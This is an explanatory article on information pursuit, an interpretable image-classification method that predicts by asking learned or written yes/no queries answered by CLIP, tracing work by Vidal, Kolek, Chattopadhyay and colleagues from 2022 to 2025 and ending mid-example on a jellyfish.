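# Learning the questions an image classifier asks: René Vidal and co-authors on query dictionaries for information pursuit

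## How information pursuit classifies an image by asking questions

Information pursuit (IP) classifies an item of data by asking a short series of questions about it. For a photograph of a bird, the questions might be about the shape of the bill or the colour of the belly. Each answer narrows the range of plausible species, and IP chooses the next question based on the answers so far. It stops once one species is probable enough. The questions and answers explain the prediction, since it depends on nothing else. Until late 2023, the questions came from a list written by people or produced by a language model. In *Learning Interpretable Queries for Explainable Image Classification with Information Pursuit*, Kolek, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2023) proposed learning the questions from the training images instead. They revised the paper around a different method in 2025.

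Donald Geman and Bruno Jedynak introduced this way of choosing questions in 1996, under the name "active testing", to track roads in satellite images. René Vidal, then at Johns Hopkins University and since 2023 at the University of Pennsylvania, came to it through work with Geman. Vidal and Geman co-wrote *Information Pursuit* (Jahangiri, Yörük and colleagues, 2017), which used the method to find plates, glasses, bottles and utensils in pictures of dining tables. Vidal also co-wrote the four papers of 2022 and 2023 that turned IP into a method of explanation. He is listed last, the position usually given to the senior author, on three of them.

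### An explanation that is also the computation

In *Interpretable by Design*, Chattopadhyay, Slocum and colleagues (2022) proposed an image classifier that can predict the class only from the questions and answers it displays. Most explanation methods instead start from a trained neural network, measure how sensitive its output is to each part of the image, and produce a map of importance scores. The researchers argued that there is little guarantee these maps reflect how the network works. They cited earlier studies in which several popular methods behaved much like edge detectors, insensitive to the network's parameters, and in which an adversary could manipulate the scores to hide a bias.

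They also compared IP with importance-score methods on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. Small patches of pixels selected by IP predicted the digit correctly 96.78% of the time, against 87.98% for the same number of patches picked by the best importance-score method. On images of clothing, IP did worse, 85.60% to 88.36%. Neither result is strong evidence about faithfulness, because the test measured how well the patches predict the label, and did so with a generative model of the kind IP itself uses to choose patches. The argument for faithfulness rests on how IP is constructed, and it covers only the step from answers to class. In practice another neural network usually supplies the answers, and the argument doesn't cover how it produces them.

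A query is a function *q* that takes an image *x* and returns an answer *q*(*x*). Kolek and colleagues give the example "Does it have wings?", which returns +1 for animals that have wings and −1 for those that do not. A yes-or-no answer like this is called a hard answer. A soft answer is a real-valued score for how well the query fits the image. The query dictionary *Q* is the fixed set of *K* queries the method can choose from, and the history is the list of query-answer pairs collected so far for one image.

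### Choosing the next question

Ideally the history would be as short as possible. Chattopadhyay and colleagues express this as a search over strategies π, where a strategy is a rule that looks at the history and either picks another query or stops:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\,[\text{number of queries}]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\,\big[d\big(P(Y\mid X),\,P(Y\mid \text{history})\big)\big]\le \varepsilon$$

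Here *X* is the image, *Y* is its class and *d* measures the distance between two probability distributions. The constraint requires the class probabilities given the history to be nearly the same as those given the whole image. An arbitrarily small tolerance ε can be met only if the dictionary is sufficient, meaning that two images with the same answers to all *K* queries always have the same class probabilities. A dictionary that contained only "Is it an animal?" would not be sufficient, because a frog and a horse get the same answer.

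Solving this problem exactly is NP-complete, hence intractable in general. IP settles for the best single step at a time:

$$q_{k+1}=\arg\max_{q\in Q}\ I\big(q(X);\,Y\mid q_{1:k}(x)\big)$$

*I* is mutual information, the amount by which the answer is expected to reduce uncertainty about the class, and *q*₁:ₖ(*x*) is the history after *k* queries. The history is empty at the start, so every image gets the same first query. The procedure ends when no remaining query would provide more than a small amount ε of information. In practice, this must hold for several steps in a row. If each image has one clear class, a simpler rule is to stop when some class reaches a probability of 1 − ε. The procedure can also stop after a fixed number of queries.

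Suppose an image is equally likely to belong to any of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Six classes are animals (bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse) and four are vehicles (airplane, car, ship, truck). Before any query, the uncertainty is log₂ 10 = 3.322 bits. If the answers are always correct, a query's information equals the entropy of its answer, −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of a yes. "Is it an animal?" has *p* = 0.6 and yields 0.971 bits. "Is it a frog?" has *p* = 0.1 and yields only 0.469 bits, because the answer is no 90% of the time. Of these two, IP selects the first, which leaves an average of 2.351 bits of uncertainty (2.585 if the answer is yes, 2 if it is no). For a picture of a frog, the series might continue as follows.

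| Query | Expected information (bits) | Answer | Classes left | Uncertainty left (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | | | 10 | 3.322 |
| Is it an animal? | 0.971 | yes | 6 | 2.585 |
| Does it have fur? | 0.918 | no | 2 | 1.000 |
| Does it have wings? | 1.000 | no | 1 | 0 |

A query's value depends on the answers so far. By the third step only bird and frog remain, so "Is it a frog?" now provides a full bit of information, as much as the query about wings. Other queries become worthless. Jahangiri and colleagues remark that nobody would ask whether a scene is urban after learning that it contains a skyscraper. If the dictionary also has queries that repeatedly split the vehicles and the furry animals in half, the average is 3.4 queries per image, the minimum for yes/no questions with ten equally likely classes. Going through the class names one by one would take 5.4 on average.

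The greedy rule does not always use the fewest possible queries. Chattopadhyay and colleagues proved that it needs, on average, at most one query more than the best strategy if the dictionary contains every possible yes/no question about the image and the image determines the label with certainty. They left open whether a similar bound holds for the limited dictionaries that people can read, but their experiments were encouraging. For an image of a great crested flycatcher, five answers (a perching shape, an all-purpose bill, a yellow belly, no yellow on the throat or upperparts) cut 200 species down to four, and after nine answers the model was 99% confident. Bird photographs took an average of 14.7 queries from a dictionary of 312.

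### Replacing the generative model with two networks

Applying the rule requires the probability of each answer for each class, given the history. Counting training images stops working after a few queries, because hardly any of them share the history of the image being classified. The 2022 version of IP therefore used a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns a probability distribution and can generate samples from it. The network modelled the answers and the class jointly, on the assumption that the answers are independent of one another given the class and a vector of hidden factors. At each step for each image, the algorithm drew a new chain of samples of those hidden factors, consistent with the history, and used them to estimate the mutual information of every query in the dictionary.

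This was slow even for digits. In *Variational Information Pursuit for Interpretable Predictions*, Chattopadhyay, Chan and colleagues (2023) timed it at about 47 seconds per step on MNIST, with 676 queries that each reveal a 3×3-pixel patch. The 2022 experiments needed 5.2 queries per digit on average, so classifying the 10,000 test images one after another would take about four weeks. Accurate generative models are also hard to train for larger images.

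Variational information pursuit (V-IP), the method of the 2023 paper, cuts the time per step to 0.11 seconds. It does so by dropping the generative model, which was only ever a means of finding the best next query. One network, the querier *g*, takes a history and outputs the next query directly. A second, the classifier *f*, takes a history and outputs class probabilities. Training adjusts their parameters, ψ and θ, to minimise

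$$\mathbb{E}_{X,S}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(Y\mid X)\ \big\|\ P_\theta(Y\mid S,\,q_\psi(X))\big)\Big],\qquad q_\psi=g_\psi(S)$$

The objective takes a randomly drawn image and a history *S* for it, adds the query the querier picks, and measures how far the classifier's probabilities then are from those the full image would justify. It measures this difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence *D*<sub>KL</sub>, which is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. The true distribution *P*(*Y* | *X*) is unknown, but the training label can replace it. The loss then becomes the usual cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to the correct class.

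It is not obvious that this should reproduce IP, and the proof turns on splitting the loss. For a given history *s* and candidate query *q*, the expected divergence equals

$$I(X;Y\mid s)\;-\;I(q(X);Y\mid s)\;+\;\text{classifier error}$$

The first term is all the information about the class that the image still holds, which neither network can change. The classifier error is the divergence between the true class probabilities, given the history and the new answer, and the classifier's estimate of them. With a perfect classifier this error is zero, and the querier can minimize the loss only by maximizing *I*(*q*(*X*); *Y* | *s*), which is IP's rule. The equivalence therefore holds only for networks that are flexible enough to represent the optimum and are trained until they reach it, and only for histories that can occur in training. The theorem does not specify how closely actual networks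 approximate it.

The useful histories for training are those that IP would produce, but producing them requires a trained querier. V-IP therefore starts with random histories. For each image, it draws a number between 0 and *K*, picks that many queries at random and hides the answers to all the others. The querier scores every query, the highest-scoring query and its answer are added to the history, and the classifier predicts from the result. Choosing the highest-scoring query is a discrete step with no useful gradient, so training uses a straight-through estimator, which keeps the discrete choice when computing the output and substitutes a smooth function when computing gradients. In a second stage, the current querier builds the histories itself, so training concentrates on situations that will come up in use. In most of the authors' tests, this second stage improved accuracy for a given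 number of queries.

V-IP's greater speed came with little loss in performance. On a combined measure of accuracy and brevity, it scored 0.716 on birds against 0.736 for the generative version, and 0.956 against 0.964 on MNIST. It scored higher than the generative version on clothing and handwritten Japanese characters. A generative method did slightly better on two medical datasets with only about 500 training cases each, which gave V-IP's two networks little to learn from.

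### Where the questions came from

V-IP still needs a dictionary, and an answer to every query for every image. The early papers took both from CUB-200, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with labels for 312 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) report in *Concept Bottleneck Models* that each label came from a single crowdworker who was not a birding expert, although later work describes the labels as expert annotations. One worker might call a belly red where another called it rufous. The IP papers adopted the usual fix, a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data are labelled as having black wings, every crow gets that label. A neural network trained on the cleaned labels then answers the queries for new photographs.

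Few datasets come with such labels. In *Variational Information Pursuit with Large Language and Multimodal Models for Interpretable Predictions*, Chan, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2023) got their queries by prompting the language model GPT-3 to list useful visual attributes and their values for each class. For "Blue Jay", the output included "Size: Medium", which became the query "medium size". This gave 204 queries for CIFAR-10, 518 for the bird dataset and 4,495 for the thousand classes of ImageNet.

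The answers came from CLIP, a model that Radford, Kim and colleagues presented in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which map images and phrases to vectors in a shared space. Training on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet moved the vectors of matching pairs closer together and those of mismatched pairs further apart. The dot product of an image vector and a text vector therefore measures how well the two match. Chan and colleagues standardised this number and used it as a soft answer, so nobody had to label the answers by hand.

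The drawback was that the CLIP scores were noisy. When Chan and colleagues converted them to yes or no and checked them against the bird labels, the two agreed 88.2% of the time. Always answering no would score about 90% on the version of the labels that Koh and colleagues used, because roughly one in ten of those labels is a yes. Chan and colleagues name noisy CLIP scores as a limitation that can severely hurt accuracy, and *A Composite Activation Function for Learning Stable Binary Representations* (2026) still lists unreliable CLIP labels among the weaknesses of concept-based classifiers.

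The best-known of those classifiers is the concept bottleneck model (CBM), which Koh and colleagues defined as a composition *f*(*g*(*x*)), where *g* scores the image on a set of named concepts and *f*, usually a single linear layer, predicts the class from those scores alone. A user can correct a wrong concept score and see the prediction change. A CBM needs the same kind of list as IP, but it computes all the scores at once, while IP collects answers one at a time and stops when it has enough to predict the class.

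Such a list is not guaranteed to be sufficient for the task. In the V-IP experiments, a network with no interpretability constraint that received all 312 bird answers reached 76.3% accuracy, while a network that saw the photographs reached 82.7%. Changing the order of the questions cannot close this gap, because it comes from information the queries leave out and from errors by the network that answers them. For news headlines, with queries about whether single words were present, the corresponding accuracies were 71.5% and 86.5%. The choice of list also affects accuracy. With CLIP answering the queries in both cases, Chan and colleagues found that the GPT-3 dictionary was about seven percentage points more accurate on birds than the original 312 attributes after 96 queries. Kolek and colleagues concluded that a dictionary written in advance is limited by its curator's expertise or by the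 wording of a prompt, and asked whether a better one could be learned from the training data.

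## December 2023: learned questions without names

In the first version of their paper, Kolek and colleagues replaced the written list of phrases with vectors learned in training. V-IP uses only the dot product of a phrase's CLIP vector with the image's, so the vector need not come from a phrase.

### Placing planes in CLIP space

Each learned query consists of a vector *v* and a threshold *t*:

$$q(x)=\begin{cases}+1 & \text{if } \left\langle \tfrac{v}{\lVert v\rVert},\,E(x)\right\rangle > t\\ -1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

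*E*(*x*) is the image's CLIP vector, which has 768 components in the model they used. The points where the dot product equals *t* form a hyperplane, a flat surface that cuts the space in two. The answer to the query is the side on which the image falls. Learning a dictionary of *K* queries means moving *K* hyperplanes until the queries' answers help to predict the class.

The threshold is not a free parameter. The researchers pass the dot product, *z*, through batch normalization, a standard neural-network layer that rescales a number by its average μ and standard deviation σ over the current batch of training images:

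$$q(x)=\operatorname{sgn}\!\left(\gamma\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta\right)$$

Training adjusts *v*, γ and β. If γ is positive, the threshold is *t* = μ − βσ/γ. At the usual starting values of γ = 1 and β = 0, the plane sits at the average score and leaves roughly half the images on each side, where a yes/no answer can carry the most information. As *v* turns during training, μ and σ change, and so does the threshold. Kolek and colleagues also tried learning an ordinary scale and threshold, but accuracy was significantly lower. This is probably because a plane can then drift to where nearly every image gets the same answer, which gives the classifier almost no information.

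The sign function is also difficult to train through because it is flat everywhere except at the jump from −1 to +1. Its gradient there is zero, so it doesn't indicate which way to move the plane. V-IP handles this with the straight-through estimator, which it already used for the querier's choice. The querier and classifier receive the exact answers, −1 or +1, but the algorithm computes gradients as if the answer were the hyperbolic tangent (tanh) of the same quantity, which rises smoothly from −1 to +1. The slope of tanh is 1 at the plane and only 0.07 two units away, so the images closest to a plane have the most influence on where it moves. Because these gradients belong to a slightly different function, a training step is not guaranteed to reduce the true loss.

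### Training the planes and the querier in turn

V-IP already had two networks to train, and the planes add a third set of parameters. Training all three at once works badly because the querier selects a plane by its position in the dictionary, such as number 17. If the plane at that position changes, what the querier has learned about when to select number 17 no longer applies.

Kolek and colleagues took their solution from signal processing, where sparse dictionary learning poses a similar problem. Sparse coding approximates a signal *x* by a weighted sum of a few vectors, called atoms, from a dictionary *D*. Learning the dictionary means finding atoms that allow good approximations of all the training signals:

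$$\min_{D,\,c_1,\dots,c_N}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert x_i-Dc_i\rVert_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert c_i\rVert_0\le\tau$$

The code *cᵢ* holds the weights for signal *i*, at most τ of which may be nonzero. Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006) designed *K-SVD*, a classic algorithm for this problem, for dictionaries with more atoms than a signal has dimensions. It alternates between finding a sparse code for each signal using the current atoms and improving the atoms to reduce the remaining error. In the 2023 method, queries take the place of atoms, the history takes the place of the code, and the error to reduce is the error in predicting the class.

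The comparison has some mathematical support. In *Information Maximization Perspective of Orthogonal Matching Pursuit with Applications to Explainable AI*, Chattopadhyay, Pilgrim and Vidal related IP to orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP), a standard method for the coding step. OMP picks the atom whose dot product with the signal is largest in absolute value. It then finds the best approximation of the signal using the atoms chosen so far, subtracts that approximation from the signal, and repeats the search on what is left, called the residual.

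To turn this into a question-asking problem, the researchers drew a random vector *Z* from a standard normal distribution. The quantity to predict is the dot product of the signal with *Z*, and each query reveals the dot product of one atom with *Z*. They proved that the uncertainty left after any set of queries depends only on the length of the residual. The most informative query is therefore the atom that shortens the residual most, which is the one that maximizes

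$$\frac{\left|\langle \Pi d_j,\ \Pi x\rangle\right|}{\lVert \Pi d_j\rVert\,\lVert \Pi x\rVert}$$

where Π removes everything that the chosen atoms already account for. OMP uses the same numerator without the division. Suppose the signal is (3, 1) and the atoms are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Both methods start with (1, 0), which leaves the residual (0, 1). OMP then scores the other two atoms 1 and 0.8 and takes (0, 1). IP scores both 1, since either of them, together with the first, reproduces the signal exactly. In simulations with random dictionaries, the two rules recovered the correct code almost equally often.

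*Enhancing Performance of Explainable AI Models with Constrained Concept Refinement* (2025) builds on this result because the result replaces computationally demanding estimates of mutual information with linear projections. The theorem does not cover image classification by V-IP. Its target is a projection of the signal rather than a class label, and the order of its queries depends only on the signal, whereas V-IP chooses each query based on earlier answers. The theorem motivates the 2023 algorithm, but the evidence for the algorithm comes from experiments.

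Training has three phases. The warm-up phase trains the planes before there is a useful querier. In the querier phase, the planes stay fixed while the querier learns to choose among them, in V-IP's usual two stages. The dictionary phase then refines the planes on the histories that the trained querier produces. For CIFAR-10, the phases took 50, 60 and 100 passes through the training images.

Without the warm-up, the querier would learn to choose among randomly placed planes. Skipping it lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 after three queries from 73% to 66%. Training everything jointly gave 83% accuracy after four queries, compared with 95% for the phased procedure. Both gaps were larger on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

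### Four answers for ten classes

The 95% on CIFAR-10 matched the accuracy of the black-box baseline, an ordinary neural network trained on the same CLIP image vectors with no interpretability constraint. Phrases from GPT-3 reached 80% after four queries, even though they had the advantage of soft answers. The learned dictionaries also outperformed GPT-3's on CIFAR-100 and on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. On CIFAR-100 the learned dictionary and the GPT-3 list each had 892 queries, so the learned dictionary's advantage there did not come from having more queries to choose from.

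A simple count shows how close these results come to the best possible. After *k* yes/no answers there are at most 2ᵏ different histories, and the classifier predicts one class for each. If the ten classes are equally common, each class it can predict accounts for at most a tenth of the images. Hence

$$\text{accuracy after } k \text{ answers}\ \le\ \min\!\left(1,\ \frac{2^k}{10}\right)$$

With yes/no questions, accuracy can't exceed 20% after one answer, 40% after two and 80% after three. The 73% measured after three answers is more than nine-tenths of that maximum. Four answers give 16 possible histories, enough to distinguish ten classes, so the limit no longer applies. By the same count, distinguishing all the classes takes at least seven answers for CIFAR-100 and at least eight for Tiny ImageNet.

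Kolek and colleagues compared dictionaries of 10, 15, 30, 50 and 100 queries on CIFAR-10. They found that larger dictionaries could reach higher accuracy but trained more slowly, with no further gain beyond some size. In principle, 15 queries are enough to give every possible history of up to three answers its own next question (1 + 2 + 4 + 8), but a larger dictionary offers more planes to choose from after each history. The quality of the image vectors had a greater effect than dictionary size, and results were far worse with a smaller CLIP model.

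In one of the paper's examples, the model classifies a photograph of a deer after four queries. One of the learned queries groups deer, horse and dog. If those are the only classes on that side of its plane, the answer for the deer rules out the other seven classes, and two more well-chosen answers can separate the remaining three. Such a query would provide 0.881 bits of information if asked first, slightly less than the 0.971 bits from "Is it an animal?"

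### Why the answers must be yes or no

The 80% for GPT-3 phrases came from soft answers, which would also have made the learned queries more accurate at short lengths. Kolek and colleagues rejected soft answers because a score is hard to interpret. Chattopadhyay, Chan and Vidal (2024) argue this more fully in *Bootstrapping Variational Information Pursuit with Large Language and Vision Models*. They consider a history interpretable only if a user, shown any image, can tell whether it would have produced the same answers. A user can do this with "Mammal: yes" but not with CLIP's score of about 0.24 for one image and the word "mammal", since nobody knows which other images would score 0.24.

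They illustrate the problem with an ImageNet photograph. The first query was about an ingredients label and had a standardized score of −1.35. Eleven queries later, when the leading candidates were bison, bighorn and Arabian camel, the model chose a query about shrimp. No reader could say why a shrimp score would help distinguish a bison from a camel, though it was evidently useful to the network.

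The difficulty is worse with learned vectors. A soft answer measures how far an image lies along the direction *v*, and training can find a direction along which many classes line up at different distances. One soft answer can then separate classes that would take several yes/no questions to separate. Kolek and colleagues tested this by running their algorithm on CIFAR-10 with soft answers. It passed 50% accuracy after a single query, whereas a single yes/no answer allows at most 20%. To be right more than half the time, the classifier must predict at least six different classes from that one score, so it must divide the score into at least six ranges. The researchers concluded that the query either mixes several concepts that are hard to disentangle or has no meaning that people would recognize.

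GPT-3 phrases with soft answers also exceeded the ceiling, reaching 25% after one query. Scores for written phrases therefore carry extra information too, though far less. Researchers who study concept bottleneck models call this leakage.

Thresholding removes the extra information, but it does not make the answers correct. Chattopadhyay and colleagues compared thresholded CLIP scores for written concepts with their own labels for 2,500 image-concept pairs per dataset. The answers matched the labels 49% to 66% of the time, depending on the dataset and the thresholding method. A hyperplane query cannot be wrong in this way, because it has no phrase to check its answer against. Having no phrase is an advantage for accuracy, but it is also the reason to doubt that the query explains anything.

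### Useful splits and nameable ones

A reader can interpret a yes/no answer only if they know what the question was. The training objective rewards planes only for answers that help predict the class, whether or not the images on one side of a plane have anything in common that a person could name.

Ten classes can be split into two groups in 511 ways, and most of these splits, unlike "animals and vehicles", have no obvious name. If the CIFAR-10 classes are numbered alphabetically from 0 to 9, the question "Is the number odd?" separates bird, cat, dog, horse and truck from airplane, car, deer, frog and ship. It provides a full bit of information, so IP would choose it over "Is it an animal?" Each number has four binary digits, and four questions about those digits identify the class. The answers could be computed from any black-box classifier's prediction, which would match that classifier's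 accuracy in four steps without explaining anything. Matching the black-box baseline after four queries is therefore no evidence that the queries are interpretable.

Restricting queries to planes does little to exclude such splits. In a space of 768 dimensions, a plane can almost always separate ten points into any two groups, and this applies to the average CLIP vectors of the ten classes. Individual images scatter around those averages, which makes some splits more reliable than others, but a split can be reliable without being meaningful.

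The best argument for the method is that CLIP learned its space from images and their captions, so directions in it often correspond to things people describe. A plane in that space is therefore more likely to match a phrase than an arbitrary function of the pixels is. But training does not keep the planes near any phrase. When the researchers started from the vectors of GPT-3's phrases instead of random vectors, training converged faster but final accuracy was slightly lower, so good accuracy evidently does not depend on starting from language.

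The query that groups deer, horse and dog shows how hard naming can be. "Four-legged animal" would fit all three, but it would also fit cats. A reader can still understand the query as the list "deer, horse or dog". On CIFAR-10 images, such a list could even pass the test that Chattopadhyay and colleagues proposed, because a user can tell which images belong to it. But the list gives no visual reason for the prediction. It narrows down the class by naming classes, and it doesn't tell the reader which side of the plane a cow would fall on.

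Vidal's group had objected to learned questions on these grounds in their 2022 paper. Chattopadhyay and colleagues examined a neural decision tree, which learns its own yes/no tests, and showed the bird photographs that its first test sent each way. No clear feature distinguished the two sets, and the researchers called explanations built from such tests unintelligible. They also noted that many subsets of the classes correspond to no visible attribute, and that requiring interpretable questions restricts IP to a tiny fraction of the possible ones. Hyperplane queries relax that restriction, which partly explains their accuracy.

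The researchers named the queries in the 2023 examples by hand after training. This is manageable for the 50 queries they used on CIFAR-10, but much less so for the 1,000 they used on Tiny ImageNet. A name chosen after training may also fit the examples someone looked at but not others. The displayed explanation then differs from the computation, which is the fault IP was meant to avoid. Kolek and colleagues listed naming by hand as a limitation, and in 2025 they replaced the free planes with queries tied to written phrases.

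## August 2025: learned questions tied to written phrases

Kolek and colleagues presented the revised method at the ICCV computer vision conference in October 2025. It ties every learned query to a written phrase throughout training. The algorithm still adjusts *K* vectors in CLIP space, but each vector now selects the nearest phrase from a large fixed pool, the query universe, instead of acting as the query itself. The querier and classifier then receive CLIP's answers for that phrase.

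### From vectors to phrases

If 𝒰 is the set of CLIP vectors of all phrases in the universe and θᵢ is a learned vector, the corresponding query is

$$q_i=\arg\min_{u\in\mathcal U}\ \lVert\theta_i-u\rVert_2^2$$

A learned vector can move some distance without changing its query, which switches only when another phrase becomes the closest. Small movements don't change the answers, so the true gradient is zero, and Kolek and colleagues again use the straight-through estimator. They compute the answer from the phrase's vector and apply the resulting gradient to θᵢ as though the two vectors were identical. Many small updates in one direction eventually move θᵢ close enough to a new phrase to select it. Researchers had already used a similar nearest-phrase step for concept bottleneck models. The formula allows two vectors to select the same phrase, which would leave the dictionary with fewer than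 *K* different queries.

To build the universe, the researchers pooled the phrase lists that GPT had written for five image classification benchmarks. They then gave captions from COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes, to a small version of Meta's language model Llama and asked it for up to 20 visual concepts per caption. They told it to use at most five words per concept, without "or" or parentheses, and gave "hoofed animal" and "urban scenery" as good examples. This produced a universe of about 300,000 phrases. Each benchmark list has fewer than 1,000, so the captions must account for more than 98% of the universe, which favours everyday objects. Most of the vocabulary for telling one sparrow from another probably comes from the few hundred phrases GPT wrote for birds.

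Kolek and colleagues do not report removing class names from the universe. This matters because "Is it a horse?" is a poor explanation for the prediction "horse". In their 2024 paper on answering queries, Chattopadhyay and colleagues dropped phrases that were too similar to a class name. Filtering each benchmark's list this way would not be enough here, because a caption or another benchmark's list could reintroduce the name. The Llama prompt includes "person riding horse" as an example of a good concept, and horse is a CIFAR-10 class.

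### How scores become answers

CLIP still supplies the answers. For each image, the method takes the dot product *sᵢ* of the image's vector with each phrase's vector, after scaling both to length one. It then rescales these scores so that the lowest in the dictionary becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, and cuts at 0.5:

$$q_i(x)=\begin{cases}1\ (\text{yes}) & \text{if } \dfrac{s_i-\min_j s_j}{\max_j s_j-\min_j s_j}>0.5\\[6pt] 0\ (\text{no}) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

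A phrase therefore gets a yes when its score lies above the midpoint between the lowest and highest scores for that image.

The following numbers are invented, but the arithmetic follows the paper's formula. Suppose a phrase scores 0.22 on a photograph, and the lowest and highest scores are 0.15 and 0.27. Its rescaled score is (0.22 − 0.15) / (0.27 − 0.15) = 0.58, so the answer is yes. If training then replaces the lowest-scoring phrase and the new minimum is 0.19, the first phrase still scores 0.22 on the same photograph, but its rescaled score falls to (0.22 − 0.19) / (0.27 − 0.19) = 0.375, and the answer becomes no.

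An answer depends on the rest of the dictionary, including phrases that never appear in the explanation. The highest-scoring phrase always gets a yes, even on a photograph that nothing in the dictionary describes. A single phrase with an unusually high score can raise the midpoint enough to turn most other answers to no. The 2023 queries had none of these effects because each plane had its own threshold for comparing images, whereas the 2025 rule compares phrases on a single image. If a phrase scores well on almost every photograph, its answer is almost always yes and carries little information, even if its exact scores differ between classes.

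This also weakens the interpretability test that Chattopadhyay and colleagues proposed, in which a user must be able to tell whether another image would have produced the same answers. The user would now need to know what a phrase means and have some idea of how the other phrases score.

### Four updates to one

In place of the long phases of 2023, Kolek and colleagues alternate between two short steps:

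1. With the dictionary frozen, update the querier and classifier four times.
2. With the querier and classifier frozen, update the *K* vectors once.

Both steps reduce the same V-IP loss. The histories are random for the first 800 passes through the training images, and then the current querier builds them for another 800.

Training freezes one side at a time for the same reason as in 2023. The querier identifies a query only by its position in the dictionary. The classifier does too, because each network receives only two lists of *K* numbers. One list holds the answers, with a zero for every query not yet asked. The other marks which queries the method has asked, which distinguishes a "no" from an unasked query. If a phrase changes from "reins" to "zebra stripes shining", the classifier still treats a yes at that position as evidence of reins. Kolek and colleagues liken the outdated querier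 to a random strategy. The answer rule adds to the disruption, because a new highest or lowest score can flip answers at positions whose phrases stayed the same. Four network updates for every dictionary update were enough to keep training stable.

To test the value of alternating, the researchers also trained everything jointly, starting from GPT's phrases in both cases.

| Dataset | Queries allowed | Alternating | Joint | Difference (points) |
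|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIVAL-10 | 10 | 98.73% | 98.26% | +0.47 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 95.12% | 87.00% | +8.12 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50 | 75.20% | 75.67% | −0.47 |
| ImageNet-100 | 50 | 83.99% | 83.88% | +0.11 |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 100 | 74.52% | 72.14% | +2.38 |
| Stanford Cars | 100 | 82.39% | 79.18% | +3.21 |

Kolek and colleagues describe these as notable gains, which is true of three datasets. On the other three, the methods are within half a point of each other. Differences that small may be chance, because the paper gives one accuracy per setting and no measure of variation between runs. Longer training probably does not explain the gains, because the joint runs had 1,500 passes in each stage rather than 800. The CIFAR-10 result is hard to explain. RIVAL-10 has the same kinds of animals and vehicles in its ten classes, yet joint training did almost as well there. If a shifting dictionary always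 confused the querier badly, joint training should have done much worse on both datasets.

### What the best dictionary would be

The paper's one theorem, Proposition 1, describes the dictionary that would minimize the training loss when the querier builds the histories. According to the proposition, this dictionary also minimizes

$$\sum_{\tau=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}_X\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(Y\mid X)\ \big\|\ P(Y\mid \text{IP's first }\tau\text{ queries and answers})\big)\Big]$$

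Each term is the divergence from the V-IP objective after τ queries. The best dictionary minimizes the sum of these terms over query budgets from 1 to *K*. The formula has the same form as the objective of sparse dictionary learning.

The proof splits the problem by first finding the best querier and classifier for each dictionary. It assumes that all history lengths from 0 to *K* − 1 are equally likely, so the loss becomes a plain average over lengths. It then applies the theorem of Chattopadhyay and colleagues that ideal V-IP networks reproduce IP. Because the querier adds one query to each history, lengths 0 to *K* − 1 become budgets 1 to *K*.

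The loss weights every query budget equally, so it does not specifically favour short explanations. The researchers similarly tuned their settings using the area under the curve of validation accuracy against query budget.

Like the V-IP theorem, the proposition holds only for ideal networks. The V-IP theorem also concerns a fixed distribution of histories, but here the querier being trained produces the histories. A querier that chose a slightly less informative first query to get a much better pair of queries could then achieve a lower total than IP, which never looks ahead. The proof does not address this case, so the result is better supported if the histories are treated as given.

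The proposition does not show that the algorithm finds the best dictionary, even with ideal networks. For CIFAR-10, the algorithm uses approximate gradients to choose 128 phrases from 300,000, and there are more than 10⁴⁸⁵ possible choices. Kolek and colleagues tried starting from GPT's list, from random phrases and from phrases chosen by clustering the universe. On all six datasets, all three led to better accuracy than using GPT's list unchanged. But the final accuracies differed by up to five points, and no starting dictionary was consistently best, so at least some runs evidently did not find the best dictionary.

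### How the phrases changed

The paper follows a few positions in the dictionary through training:

| Starting list | Start | Midway | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | reins | mustang | zebra stripes shining |
| GPT | wide mouth | feeding mouth | freight maul |
| GPT | driver | driver on the road | van on the road |
| Random | travel distance | horns sound | body with horns |
| Random | wood or gas fueled | large antelopes | horns blaring |
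| Clustering | ceiling beam | vintage sedan | station wagon body |

Some of the changes are clear improvements. A photograph can show "body with horns", which separates some animals from others, but not "travel distance". "Van on the road" is a more useful question about a vehicle than "driver", because a driver may be too small to see.

Other phrases are harder to justify as queries. "Freight maul" has no obvious meaning, and "horns blaring" describes a sound. The second query was "large antelopes" midway through training, so it may have shifted from animal horns to vehicle horns, and a reader can't tell which kind raises CLIP's score. The loss still doesn't depend on what the words mean.

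The conference abstract describes the method as "preserving interpretability", which the paper justifies by arguing that every learned query corresponds to exactly one known phrase. This improves on the hyperplane queries, which the researchers had to name by hand, but it guarantees only that each question has a wording. How understandable the explanation is also depends on whether the wording makes sense and CLIP's answer agrees with it.

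### A jellyfish in eleven questions

The paper's main example is a photograph of a jellyfish from ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Of the first four queries, only "spaghetti-like strands" gets a yes, presumably because of the tentacles. The next answers are no to "lizard", yes to "swims" and no to "duck quaking". The querier then selects "anemone". CLIP's answer of yes is wrong, but it leaves jellyfish and sea anemone as the main candidates. A yes to "UFO" strongly favours jellyfish, which Kolek and colleagues attribute to the shape of its bell. A no to "gray and brown fur" removes the small remaining probability of a sea lion, and a no to "insect or slug" removes that of a chambered nautilus, a mollusc with a coiled shell.

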